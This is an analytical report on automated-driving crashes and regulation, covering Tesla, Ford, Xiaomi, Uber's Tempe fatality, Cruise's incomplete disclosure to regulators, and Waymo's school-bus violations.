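The most advanced inquiry concerns poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, as Electrek reported. It moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Since 2021 Tesla has moved from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which sun glare, fog or dust can blind. The system is supposed to detect this and warn the driver, but NHTSA lists nine crashes in which it may have failed to. In several of them the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it,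 according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, and Tesla's analysis indicated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA was still asking Tesla for data in a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

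Tesla has a better answer here than in the Autopilot cases, because a driver who is watching can see fog as well as any camera. But a driver who has learned to expect a warning when the system is performing poorly may assume that it is working well when no warning appears. People supervising simulated vehicles in Coventry seem to have made the same assumption about a coloured border.

The second inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic offences such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Even a watchful driver gets little warning of this, since a car about to run a red light looks much like one about to brake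 late. The third inquiry is into whether Tesla reports its crashes properly.

NHTSA is also investigating Ford's BlueCruise. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and later upgraded it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) refers to four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. IoT World Today's *NHTSA expands investigation into Ford's BlueCruise hands free tech* reported that the agency has identified limits in how the system detects stationary vehicles and has warned of false detections above 62 mph.

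Ford's four crashes are not comparable with Tesla's hundreds because the two companies learn of crashes differently. Manufacturers must report serious crashes under partial automation once they learn of them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 and Ford 35, according to the NTSB. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars send automatically. Ford's cars did not send the company the data it needed to identify such crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called.

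### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing three university students. Three days later Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's records. The car had been steering itself at 116 km/h towards roadworks that closed its lane and sent traffic onto the opposite carriageway. It detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. About a second later the driver took over, braking and steering. The car hit the barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, at about 97 km/h.

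This driver reacted quickly compared with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the simulator studies. The driver may still have been inattentive earlier, since the car had issued a hands-off warning about eight minutes before, and an alert driver might have noticed the roadworks signs. But if Xiaomi's timeline is right, the warning just before the crash came too late for almost anyone to avoid it. Xiaomi also said that the car's emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. Drivers were unlikely to know about this limitation, or about the one in Ford's cruise control.

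The timeline comes from the company whose product crashed, and no independent report comparable to the NTSB's supports it here. Chinese regulators did react faster than American ones, telling manufacturers within weeks to stop advertising such systems as autonomous.

### Warnings, product names and what the cars allowed

Manufacturers reply that they tell drivers to pay attention. Ford writes in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Tesla likewise says that FSD requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

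The case for holding the drivers responsible has some merit. Drink-driving is illegal with or without BlueCruise, and people crash ordinary cars while looking at navigation screens. In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver's glances at the screen were each shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines treat as acceptable, although he had already set off two alerts by looking away for at least five seconds. He also understood the system. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity was not a factor in any of its investigations of partial automation, so these drivers cannot easily claim that they were uninformed.

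The same finding weakens the reply, however. If drivers who know the rules stop watching anyway, telling them the rules again is unlikely to help. What the Mach-E demanded in practice was also much less than what its manual and the law did:

| What the driver was supposed to do | What the car allowed |
|---|---|
| Watch the road at all times | Looking away for almost five seconds at a time, with glances of 0.2 seconds in between |
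| Not use a hand-held phone | Looking at a phone held above the steering wheel |
| Keep to the speed limit | Hands-free cruising at up to 80 mph, whatever the limit |
| Allow for the system's weaknesses at high speed | Cruising at up to 113 mph (182 km/h) with hands on the wheel |

Drivers learn what a system requires by using it, and after months of use they may come to treat what the right-hand column describes as the real rule. In one study that the NTSB cites, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel triggered a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

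What a partial automation system lets drivers do may mislead them at least as much as names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", which critics often blame. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed owners of three makes of car and found that the share who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. The highest share was among owners of cars with General Motors' Super Cruise, which has a more modest name than Tesla's Autopilot but lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The survey can't separate the effect of a system's name from the effect of what it lets drivers do, since different people buy different cars.

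These crashes were not authority mismatches in the York team's sense, because the drivers had both the responsibility and the power to act. The brake pedal worked in both Fords, and pressing it would have overridden the automation at once. But the design made it easy for drivers to lose the attention they needed to brake. "Model mismatch" comes closer, at least for San Antonio, where the software's model of an attentive driver was dangerously wrong.

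The NTSB would like manufacturers to design systems that keep drivers involved, instead of only detecting when they stop paying attention. One approach is to let the driver and the car share the steering. Research the board cites found that such systems hold the lane less precisely, and that drivers pay more attention because they can feel the imprecision. Shared steering works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel, so a manufacturer that adopted it would have to give up hands-free driving as well as a little steering precision.

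## Uber's safety management and the Tempe crash

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division developing the company's automated cars, had fitted the car with its own automated driving system. The Ford and Tesla drivers were private owners on their own journeys, but the safety operator at the wheel in Tempe was an employee trained to supervise the car, and she was streaming a television show on her phone.

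The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It lists weak risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and attributes both to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. The case is therefore a good test of whether management failings cause crashes or are simply what investigators find when they examine a company after a crash.

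### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's system classified each object around the car and then predicted where it would go, using machine learning for both steps (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). If the system classified something in a traffic lane as a vehicle or a bicycle, it normally predicted that the object would continue along that lane. It treated an unknown object as stationary. The system used an object's earlier positions to refine its prediction, but discarded them whenever the classification changed.

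Herzberg was walking across the lanes from the car's left. The distances in this table are based on the car's recorded speeds, which stayed between 43 and 45 mph (about 70 km/h) until the last second.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Distance to impact | Distance covered before the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 110 m | 8 m |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | 102 m | 20 m |
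| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 82 m | 6 m |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Alternating between the next lane and stationary | 76 m | 26 m |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 50 m | 2 m |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 48 m | 20 m |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 28 m | 6 m |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | 22 m | 19 m |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | 4 m | 4 m |

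The NTSB estimated distances of 107 metres at first detection and 74 metres at 3.9 seconds before impact, both within three metres of these figures. The car had covered 88 of the 110 metres before the system recognised an emergency.

The sensors worked throughout and recorded Herzberg moving steadily sideways. Software that kept her earlier positions, regardless of how it classified her, could have projected her path into the car's lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual account of the software, explains that the system could predict such a path for someone it consistently recognised as a pedestrian, but the system never classified Herzberg as one.

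### What earlier braking could have done

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over, but it did not alert her when that second began. If the danger remained and braking up to the system's limits would prevent the collision, it braked that hard. If braking up to those limits could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently instead.

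In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber had introduced the delay because it reasonably feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The investigators do not say whether sudden braking caused any of those rear-end collisions.

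Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. The next table compares this with the system's limits, ignoring the one-second delay and the rule against braking only to make a crash less severe. The figures assume constant braking once the brakes reach full force.

| Braking starts | Distance left | With the car's full braking | Within the system's limits |
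|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds before impact | 48 m | Stops after 22 m | Stops after 42 m |
| 1.5 seconds before | 28 m | Stops after 21 m | Hits at about 30 mph (48 km/h) |
| 1.2 seconds before | 22 m | Stops after 21 m, if the brakes act at once | Hits at 31 to 35 mph (50 to 56 km/h) |
| 0.2 seconds before | 4 m | Hits at about 36 mph (58 km/h) | Hits at about 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the system increased its braking so slowly. The more serious failure came earlier, when the car still had room to stop but the system kept discarding the evidence that it should.

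Slowing down would have given Herzberg time to get clear, even if the car had not stopped completely. Volvo simulated how its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off, would have performed. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 of 20 simulated variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

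Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed perfect sensors. The result is also better than the specification the NTSB gives, under which the system worked only up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by at most 30 mph. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, is more persuasive. It used the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

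### The decisions behind the technical failures

Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, but its engineers did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian. Operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers during tests.

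Volvo's emergency braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was on. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority. It could presumably have done so earlier if it had treated the loss of emergency braking as a reason to delay testing.

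The 2024 paper reports that the operator believed the automatic braking was still on, but the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge of Uber's system as a factor.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a driver who watched the road and a second person who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, gave both jobs to the driver and used the spare staff to run more cars. The change also removed a second observer, whose presence would have deterred most drivers from watching television.

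A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber's rules called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

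On the night of the crash, the safety operator looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap, along the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. At 45 mph, a car travels more than half a kilometre in that time. If the trip was typical of her work, a supervisor could have seen the problem by watching a few minutes of video.

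Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or full-time safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. That person was therefore responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe enough to run.

### What a safety management system requires

A safety management system is an organisation's formal structure of duties, procedures and checks for finding and controlling risks. *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* traces the idea to the 1970s and 1980s, when regulators began to look beyond technical details to how companies made decisions. The inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster did much to promote the idea by recommending that offshore operators submit a safety case for official acceptance. Safety management systems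 later became a legal requirement in several high-risk industries.

The usual version has four parts, and the NTSB found weaknesses in all of them at Uber:

| Part | What it requires | Uber before the crash | Uber afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Clear duties, methods and lines of responsibility | No safety plan or safety department | A separate safety department under an experienced head |
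| Risk management | Finding hazards and deciding how to control them | Jaywalkers left out of the software; backup braking and second operator removed | Jaywalkers included; Volvo's braking kept on; two operators per car |
| Safety assurance | Checking that the controls work | Cameras installed but recordings seldom reviewed | A camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds |
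| Safety promotion | Training and open communication about safety | Phone ban set out in a general booklet that staff did not sign | Separate signed policies, more training, and a right for any employee to ask for testing to stop |

Uber also stopped discarding an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and ended the one-second delay. It allowed emergency braking to build up four times as fast and to operate even when it could only make a crash less severe. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber limited the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). At that speed, full braking stops the car in about 7 metres instead of 21.

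Uber reported that the new software, tested in a simulation of the crash, recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was an easy test, because the engineers already knew which case the software had to handle. The limits on working hours were also an improvement, but operators could still spend two hours in the driver's seat before a compulsory break. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring suggests this was too long.

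Uber expected the complete safety management system to take four to five years. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a rival developer, so Uber never got to show whether the finished system worked. Sumwalt told the Senate that the board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers running similar tests.

### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

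The evidence for safety management systems is encouraging but limited. *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare* (de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 review of aviation, shipping and railways, which concluded that these systems improved safety, for instance by lowering accident rates. But transport companies adopted them while also buying better equipment and following new regulations, so their effect is hard to isolate.

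Their own review covers patient safety in five countries, of which only the Netherlands had explicitly adopted the approach nationwide. From 2008 to 2012, Dutch hospitals had to introduce a certified safety management system and follow guidelines on ten dangers, such as mixing up patients. The programme aimed to halve adverse events and potentially preventable deaths within five years. Some aspects of safety improved, but hospitals varied widely in what they implemented and in their results.

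The hospitals introduced the management system and the guidelines together, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. The programme also covered every public hospital, which left no obvious comparison group. De Bell and colleagues drew no firm conclusions about effectiveness because most of the documents they found described policies without evaluating them.

None of this evidence concerns automated cars, so the case for requiring their developers to have such a system rests on analogy and on the fact that some of its checks address failures that occurred in Tempe. A certificate alone would not be enough, because Uber already had a phone ban, a drug-testing policy and cameras, and it applied all three inconsistently.

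### The crash in the York framework

McDermid and colleagues argue that the system's technical weaknesses need not have led to a death, and that management and governance had failed to contain them. Their diagram of the crash traces four chains:

| Layer | Cause of complexity | Consequence | Systemic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Business needs accommodated at the expense of safety regulation | No safety regulations or standards for automated driving | Failure to regulate accountability |
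| Management | Incentives that rewarded operators for not intervening | No effective safety culture | Poor engineering processes and oversight of operators |
| Task and technical: the car | Unpredictable pedestrians | A situation that the design did not foresee | Failure to detect the pedestrian |
| Task and technical: the operator | A dull but critical supervisory task | Lost concentration | Failure to notice that the system had failed |

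The diagram also lists human supervision, backup technical systems and a safety management system as controls that did not work. It correctly presents the operator's lapse as one failure among several, but some entries don't match the investigation. The car detected Herzberg from 110 metres away but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. The NTSB report does not mention incentives for non-intervention. It says that Uber based this operator's award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The diagram names casual labour as an aggravating factor, but the NTSB did not find this, and Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training.

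As with smart motorways, the diagram does not use the framework's eight labels. Model mismatch fits, because the car's software modelled Herzberg as a stationary object or a bicycle travelling along the next lane. The operator could have braked at any moment, so authority mismatch does not fit. "Unanticipated risks" is also doubtful, since Uber's training course anticipated jaywalkers.

### Did management cause the crash?

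Several facts support the case against blaming management. The operator knew about the phone ban and had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. According to the NTSB, she would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and start responding if she had been watching the road. Uber's fleet had also driven the route about 50,000 times, so the same weaknesses had usually done no visible harm.

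The estimate of the operator's chances is reasonable but not certain. A police officer driving at 5 mph was 194 metres away when he saw a colleague standing in for Herzberg, but he knew where to look. Herzberg wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. The average takeover time in the simulator studies was 2.72 seconds, which falls within the two-to-four-second window, so some attentive operators might have reacted too late. But the board's calculation is conservative about braking, because in it the driver brakes about two seconds before impact, when the car was still some 38 metres away and needed only 21 metres to stop.

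Even if an attentive operator would certainly have stopped in time, management could still be a cause, because Uber had made her the main defence against errors it expected its unfinished software to make. The crash required both her distraction and the absence of anything else that could stop the car. The 50,000 trips are too few to show that the arrangement was safe. At 11.2 miles each, they total about 560,000 miles, whereas American drivers cover tens of millions of miles for every road death.

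Uber's failings did not all matter equally, and asking what would have happened without each one helps to separate them:

- **Switching off Volvo's braking** has the strongest claim to be a cause. The equipment was already in the car, and an independent test suggests that it would have prevented the collision or made it much less severe.
- **Removing the second operator and neglecting the videos** probably mattered. Either a colleague in the next seat or a supervisor who checked might have stopped the operator from watching television, but nobody can test this.
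- **Having no safety department** mattered only indirectly. Such a department would have had to notice the other problems and have the authority to correct them.
- **Neglecting drug tests and having no fatigue programme** reflect badly on the company but did not cause this crash, because the NTSB ruled out impairment and fatigue.

All of these look more obvious in hindsight than they were, so it is fairer to judge Uber by what it knew on the morning of 18 March. It knew that it had switched off Volvo's braking, that pedestrians crossed where they should not, and that even its infrequent checks had caught 18 operators using phones. Decades of research had shown that people monitor reliable machines poorly. Nobody could have predicted this particular collision, but the company had enough information to see that relying on one unsupervised operator was dangerous. Bruce Landsberg, the board's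 vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He applied the term "automation complacency" both to the operator and to Uber's decision to remove the observer.

"Inadequate safety culture" explains the crash less well than Uber's specific decisions do. The NTSB defines safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect an organisation's approach to safety. It infers that Uber's culture was poor largely from the missing staff, the unused videos and the unenforced rules, then describes these as consequences of that culture. Dekker objected to the same circularity in explanations based on complacency. To establish culture as a separate cause, investigators would need independent evidence, such as staff surveys from before the crash or records of managers dismissing warnings. The missing safety department and the unwatched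 videos can be established without inferring anything about culture, and a regulator could have checked for both before the car went out.

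## Driverless fleets: remote staff, incident response and disclosure

Uber's safety operator was watching television, but she could still reach the brake pedal. A robotaxi in commercial service has nobody in the driver's seat, so when something goes wrong, people elsewhere have to do what a driver would have done. They include staff in another state who respond to the car's requests for help, managers in a control room, field crews who drive out to a stranded vehicle, and the police and firefighters who may reach it first. Each of them sees only part of what happened, so the company has to assemble the full account, and regulators largely depend on the company to report it.

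### What remote staff can do

A company can help a driverless car from a distance in two ways. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes over a data link. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. A remote assistant therefore has uneven authority over the car. The assistant may be unable to stop it in an emergency, but can send it forward with a one-word answer when its software is unsure.

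This happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives the sequence:

1. An empty car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.
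2. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave that answer. The assistant may have had a poor view of the scene, too little time or the wrong training, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

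Whatever the reason, it seems unwise to let one answer decide whether the car passes the bus. Waiting would delay the car by a minute or two, while passing wrongly could kill a child. The car could have waited until its own sensors showed the stop arms folding away, and asked for help only if the wait became unusually long.

Remote staff can also receive more requests than they can answer promptly. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and there were so many requests at once that staff answered late.

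If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 needs a one-minute answer from remote staff once an hour, about 17 people working without a break can keep up. If a power cut means each car needs an answer every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 people. Experiments on remote supervision usually give vehicles unrelated problems rather than the shared, simultaneous problem that a power cut causes. A company that staffs for an average day will be short of people during a power cut, when the emergency services most need clear streets.

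The third limit is time, and it mattered most in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had carried passengers in San Francisco without drivers since 2021. After the collision, it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car's behaviour. Cruise published both reviews, with parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

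At 9.29 pm a woman was crossing a street near the corner of 5th and Market against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The Nissan's driver later fled.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph (35 km/h) without braking | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
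| 1.17 before | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph (29 km/h) |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph (31 km/h) |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 after | It stops, for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
| 1.83 after | It moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
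| 8.8 after | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

The first impact is weak evidence against Cruise. To avoid it, the car would have had to start braking by the time she landed, about 6.5 metres ahead. Exponent estimates that a driver needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and about another second to stop, so a human would probably have hit her too. Exponent does name one shortcoming in the software as a contributing factor. The software predicted where the Nissan and the woman would each go, but did not consider that they might collide and that she might end up in the car's lane.

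The second movement is much harder to defend. It resulted from a chain of errors:

- Just before the impact, the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane.
- The collision software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
- For a side impact, the design called for pulling over to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.
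- The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it moved on to look for one.

Pulling over after a minor bump is a sensible rule, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. It becomes dangerous when the software is wrong about what the car hit and nothing checks underneath. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because the system treated a mismatch in its wheel speeds as a fault. Otherwise, it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet (30 metres) to find a place to pull over.

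Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This is the clearest disadvantage of having nobody in the car. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona received a recording within seconds, but the car had moved off less than two seconds after the impact. Remote staff could then do little except talk to the emergency crews through the car, and the crews repeatedly told them to keep it parked. Cruise's field staff arrived 10 to 15 minutes after the collision.

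### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Cruise had scattered evidence of the dragging that night. According to the company's interview notes, one remote assistant could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. Cruise did not interview them until 10 and 12 October.

A contractor at the scene saw blood two or three car lengths behind the car and photographed the trail. He was told to bring his phone in instead of posting the pictures to the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached the company's database by 2.23 am. A 45-second video of the whole event was ready at 2.14 am, but staff were not notified until 6.28 am, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

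An engineer, Matt Wood, worked out what had happened from the remote assistance data and posted this to an internal channel with 77 members at 3.45 am. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at meetings at 6.00 and 6.45 am, before Cruise had briefed any regulator.

By then the company's leaders were preoccupied with the press. Early reports had blamed the Cruise car for the collision and left out the Nissan, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Correcting that mistake was reasonable, but it took attention from almost everything else. More than 200 employees passed through an online "war room" with no one clearly in charge. At least one of them said that Cruise had abandoned its written plan for such emergencies as too laborious. The company disbanded its crisis team the same evening.

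Engineers also asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case". Cruise kept running driverless cars with the same flaw for another three weeks. A regulator who knew about the dragging could have challenged that decision at once.

### What Cruise told each regulator

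Cruise planned to play the full video and answer any questions. Its staff did not intend to raise the dragging themselves, although a company lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" while preparing for the first federal briefing. Wood played the video over a poor home internet connection.

| Audience | First briefing | What Cruise said about the dragging | When they received or saw the full video |
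|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 3 October, 10.30 am | Nothing, and the video failed before the second movement | 3 October, 1.40 pm |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | 3 October, 11.30 am | Nothing; the two sides dispute which video Cruise played | 13 October, unless the DMV saw it on 3 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services | 3 October, about 12.30 pm | Nothing; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October |
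| San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials | 3 October, 3.30 pm | Confirmed it after the officials noticed it | 3 October, at the meeting |
| Journalists | Night of 2 to 3 October | That the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact | Cruise did not show it to them |

In the afternoon meeting with the city's officials, the connection worked, the officials saw the car move with the woman underneath, and Cruise answered their questions. This suggests that the plan could succeed, but only if the equipment worked and the audience noticed the important seconds for themselves.

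Federal rules require a crash report to describe events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's first two written reports left out the dragging. Cruise had left much of the reporting to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he filed the first report on 3 October. In the second report, a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates, and no lawyer appears to have reviewed it. Cruise first described the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM had pressed for it.

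The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the cars might respond unsafely to pedestrians and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the manoeuvre.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to deceive them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which the company would hardly have done if it had planned to hide the dragging from California's regulators.

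That argument counts against a coordinated cover-up, but it does not cover everyone's conduct. The review found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. One interviewee gave a second-hand account of a briefing attendee saying that Cruise had "dodged a bullet". Anyone who was relieved that the DMV had missed the dragging knew that it had, and should have spoken up. The evidence about the press is worse. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, hours after senior members of the team had learned otherwise.

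The review also has limits as evidence. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Cruise later also paid a criminal penalty over its reporting.

Luu, an engineer, observes that much of what the review condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most. If so, replacing a few executives would not have been enough, because their successors might have brought the same habits from elsewhere in the industry.

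The car's error fits the York team's "model mismatch" well, since the software placed the woman beside the car when she was in front of it. The failure to disclose does not clearly fit any of the eight categories. "Inadequate regulatory control" is the closest, but it covers regulators who allow an unsafe design, and here the regulators lacked the facts they needed to judge the design.

### Penalties and the end of the service

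In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Cruise said the new software would have kept the car involved in the 2 October incident stationary. Vogt resigned and the company dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise also laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees.

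The fines were small by comparison. Cruise had written in a blog post that it "proactively" shared information with its regulators, including the full video. In a sworn statement for the CPUC (2023), a member of the commission's staff called this inaccurate, because Cruise had provided the video only in response to a formal request. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. In a ruling, the CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the commission lacked a full account. Cruise eventually paid the larger sum, the maximum available, according to Claims Journal's *GM's Self-Driving Cruise Unit To Pay $112K for Delaying Crash Report* (2024). In September 2024 it also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports (Chapman, Associated Press, 2024).

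Losing the permits and public trust harmed Cruise far more. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and use Cruise's technology for driver assistance instead.

### Waymo and the school buses

The Cruise investigations are finished, but the main federal inquiries into Waymo are still open. NHTSA began the first in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. According to the document that opened the inquiry, the agency expected to find more cases because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

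Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars sometimes drove on after correctly stopping for a school bus. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a stopped car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved. The older feature had caused no such trouble before the new prediction method, so testing either one alone might not have revealed the problem.

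Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

Austin's school district had counted 19 incidents by the time it wrote to Waymo to complain. According to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said software updates were in place. Waymo did not finish updating all its cars until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved the old software. The old software cannot explain the incidents in January, by which time the district had documented 23.

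The school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school (Education Week, 2026). Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had complied or planned to. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin officials said Waymo had not paused its service.

The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026 and later added another Austin incident, from 25 March, the radio station Talk1370 reported. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

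NHTSA now has similar doubts. In November 2026 it closed its first inquiry and opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

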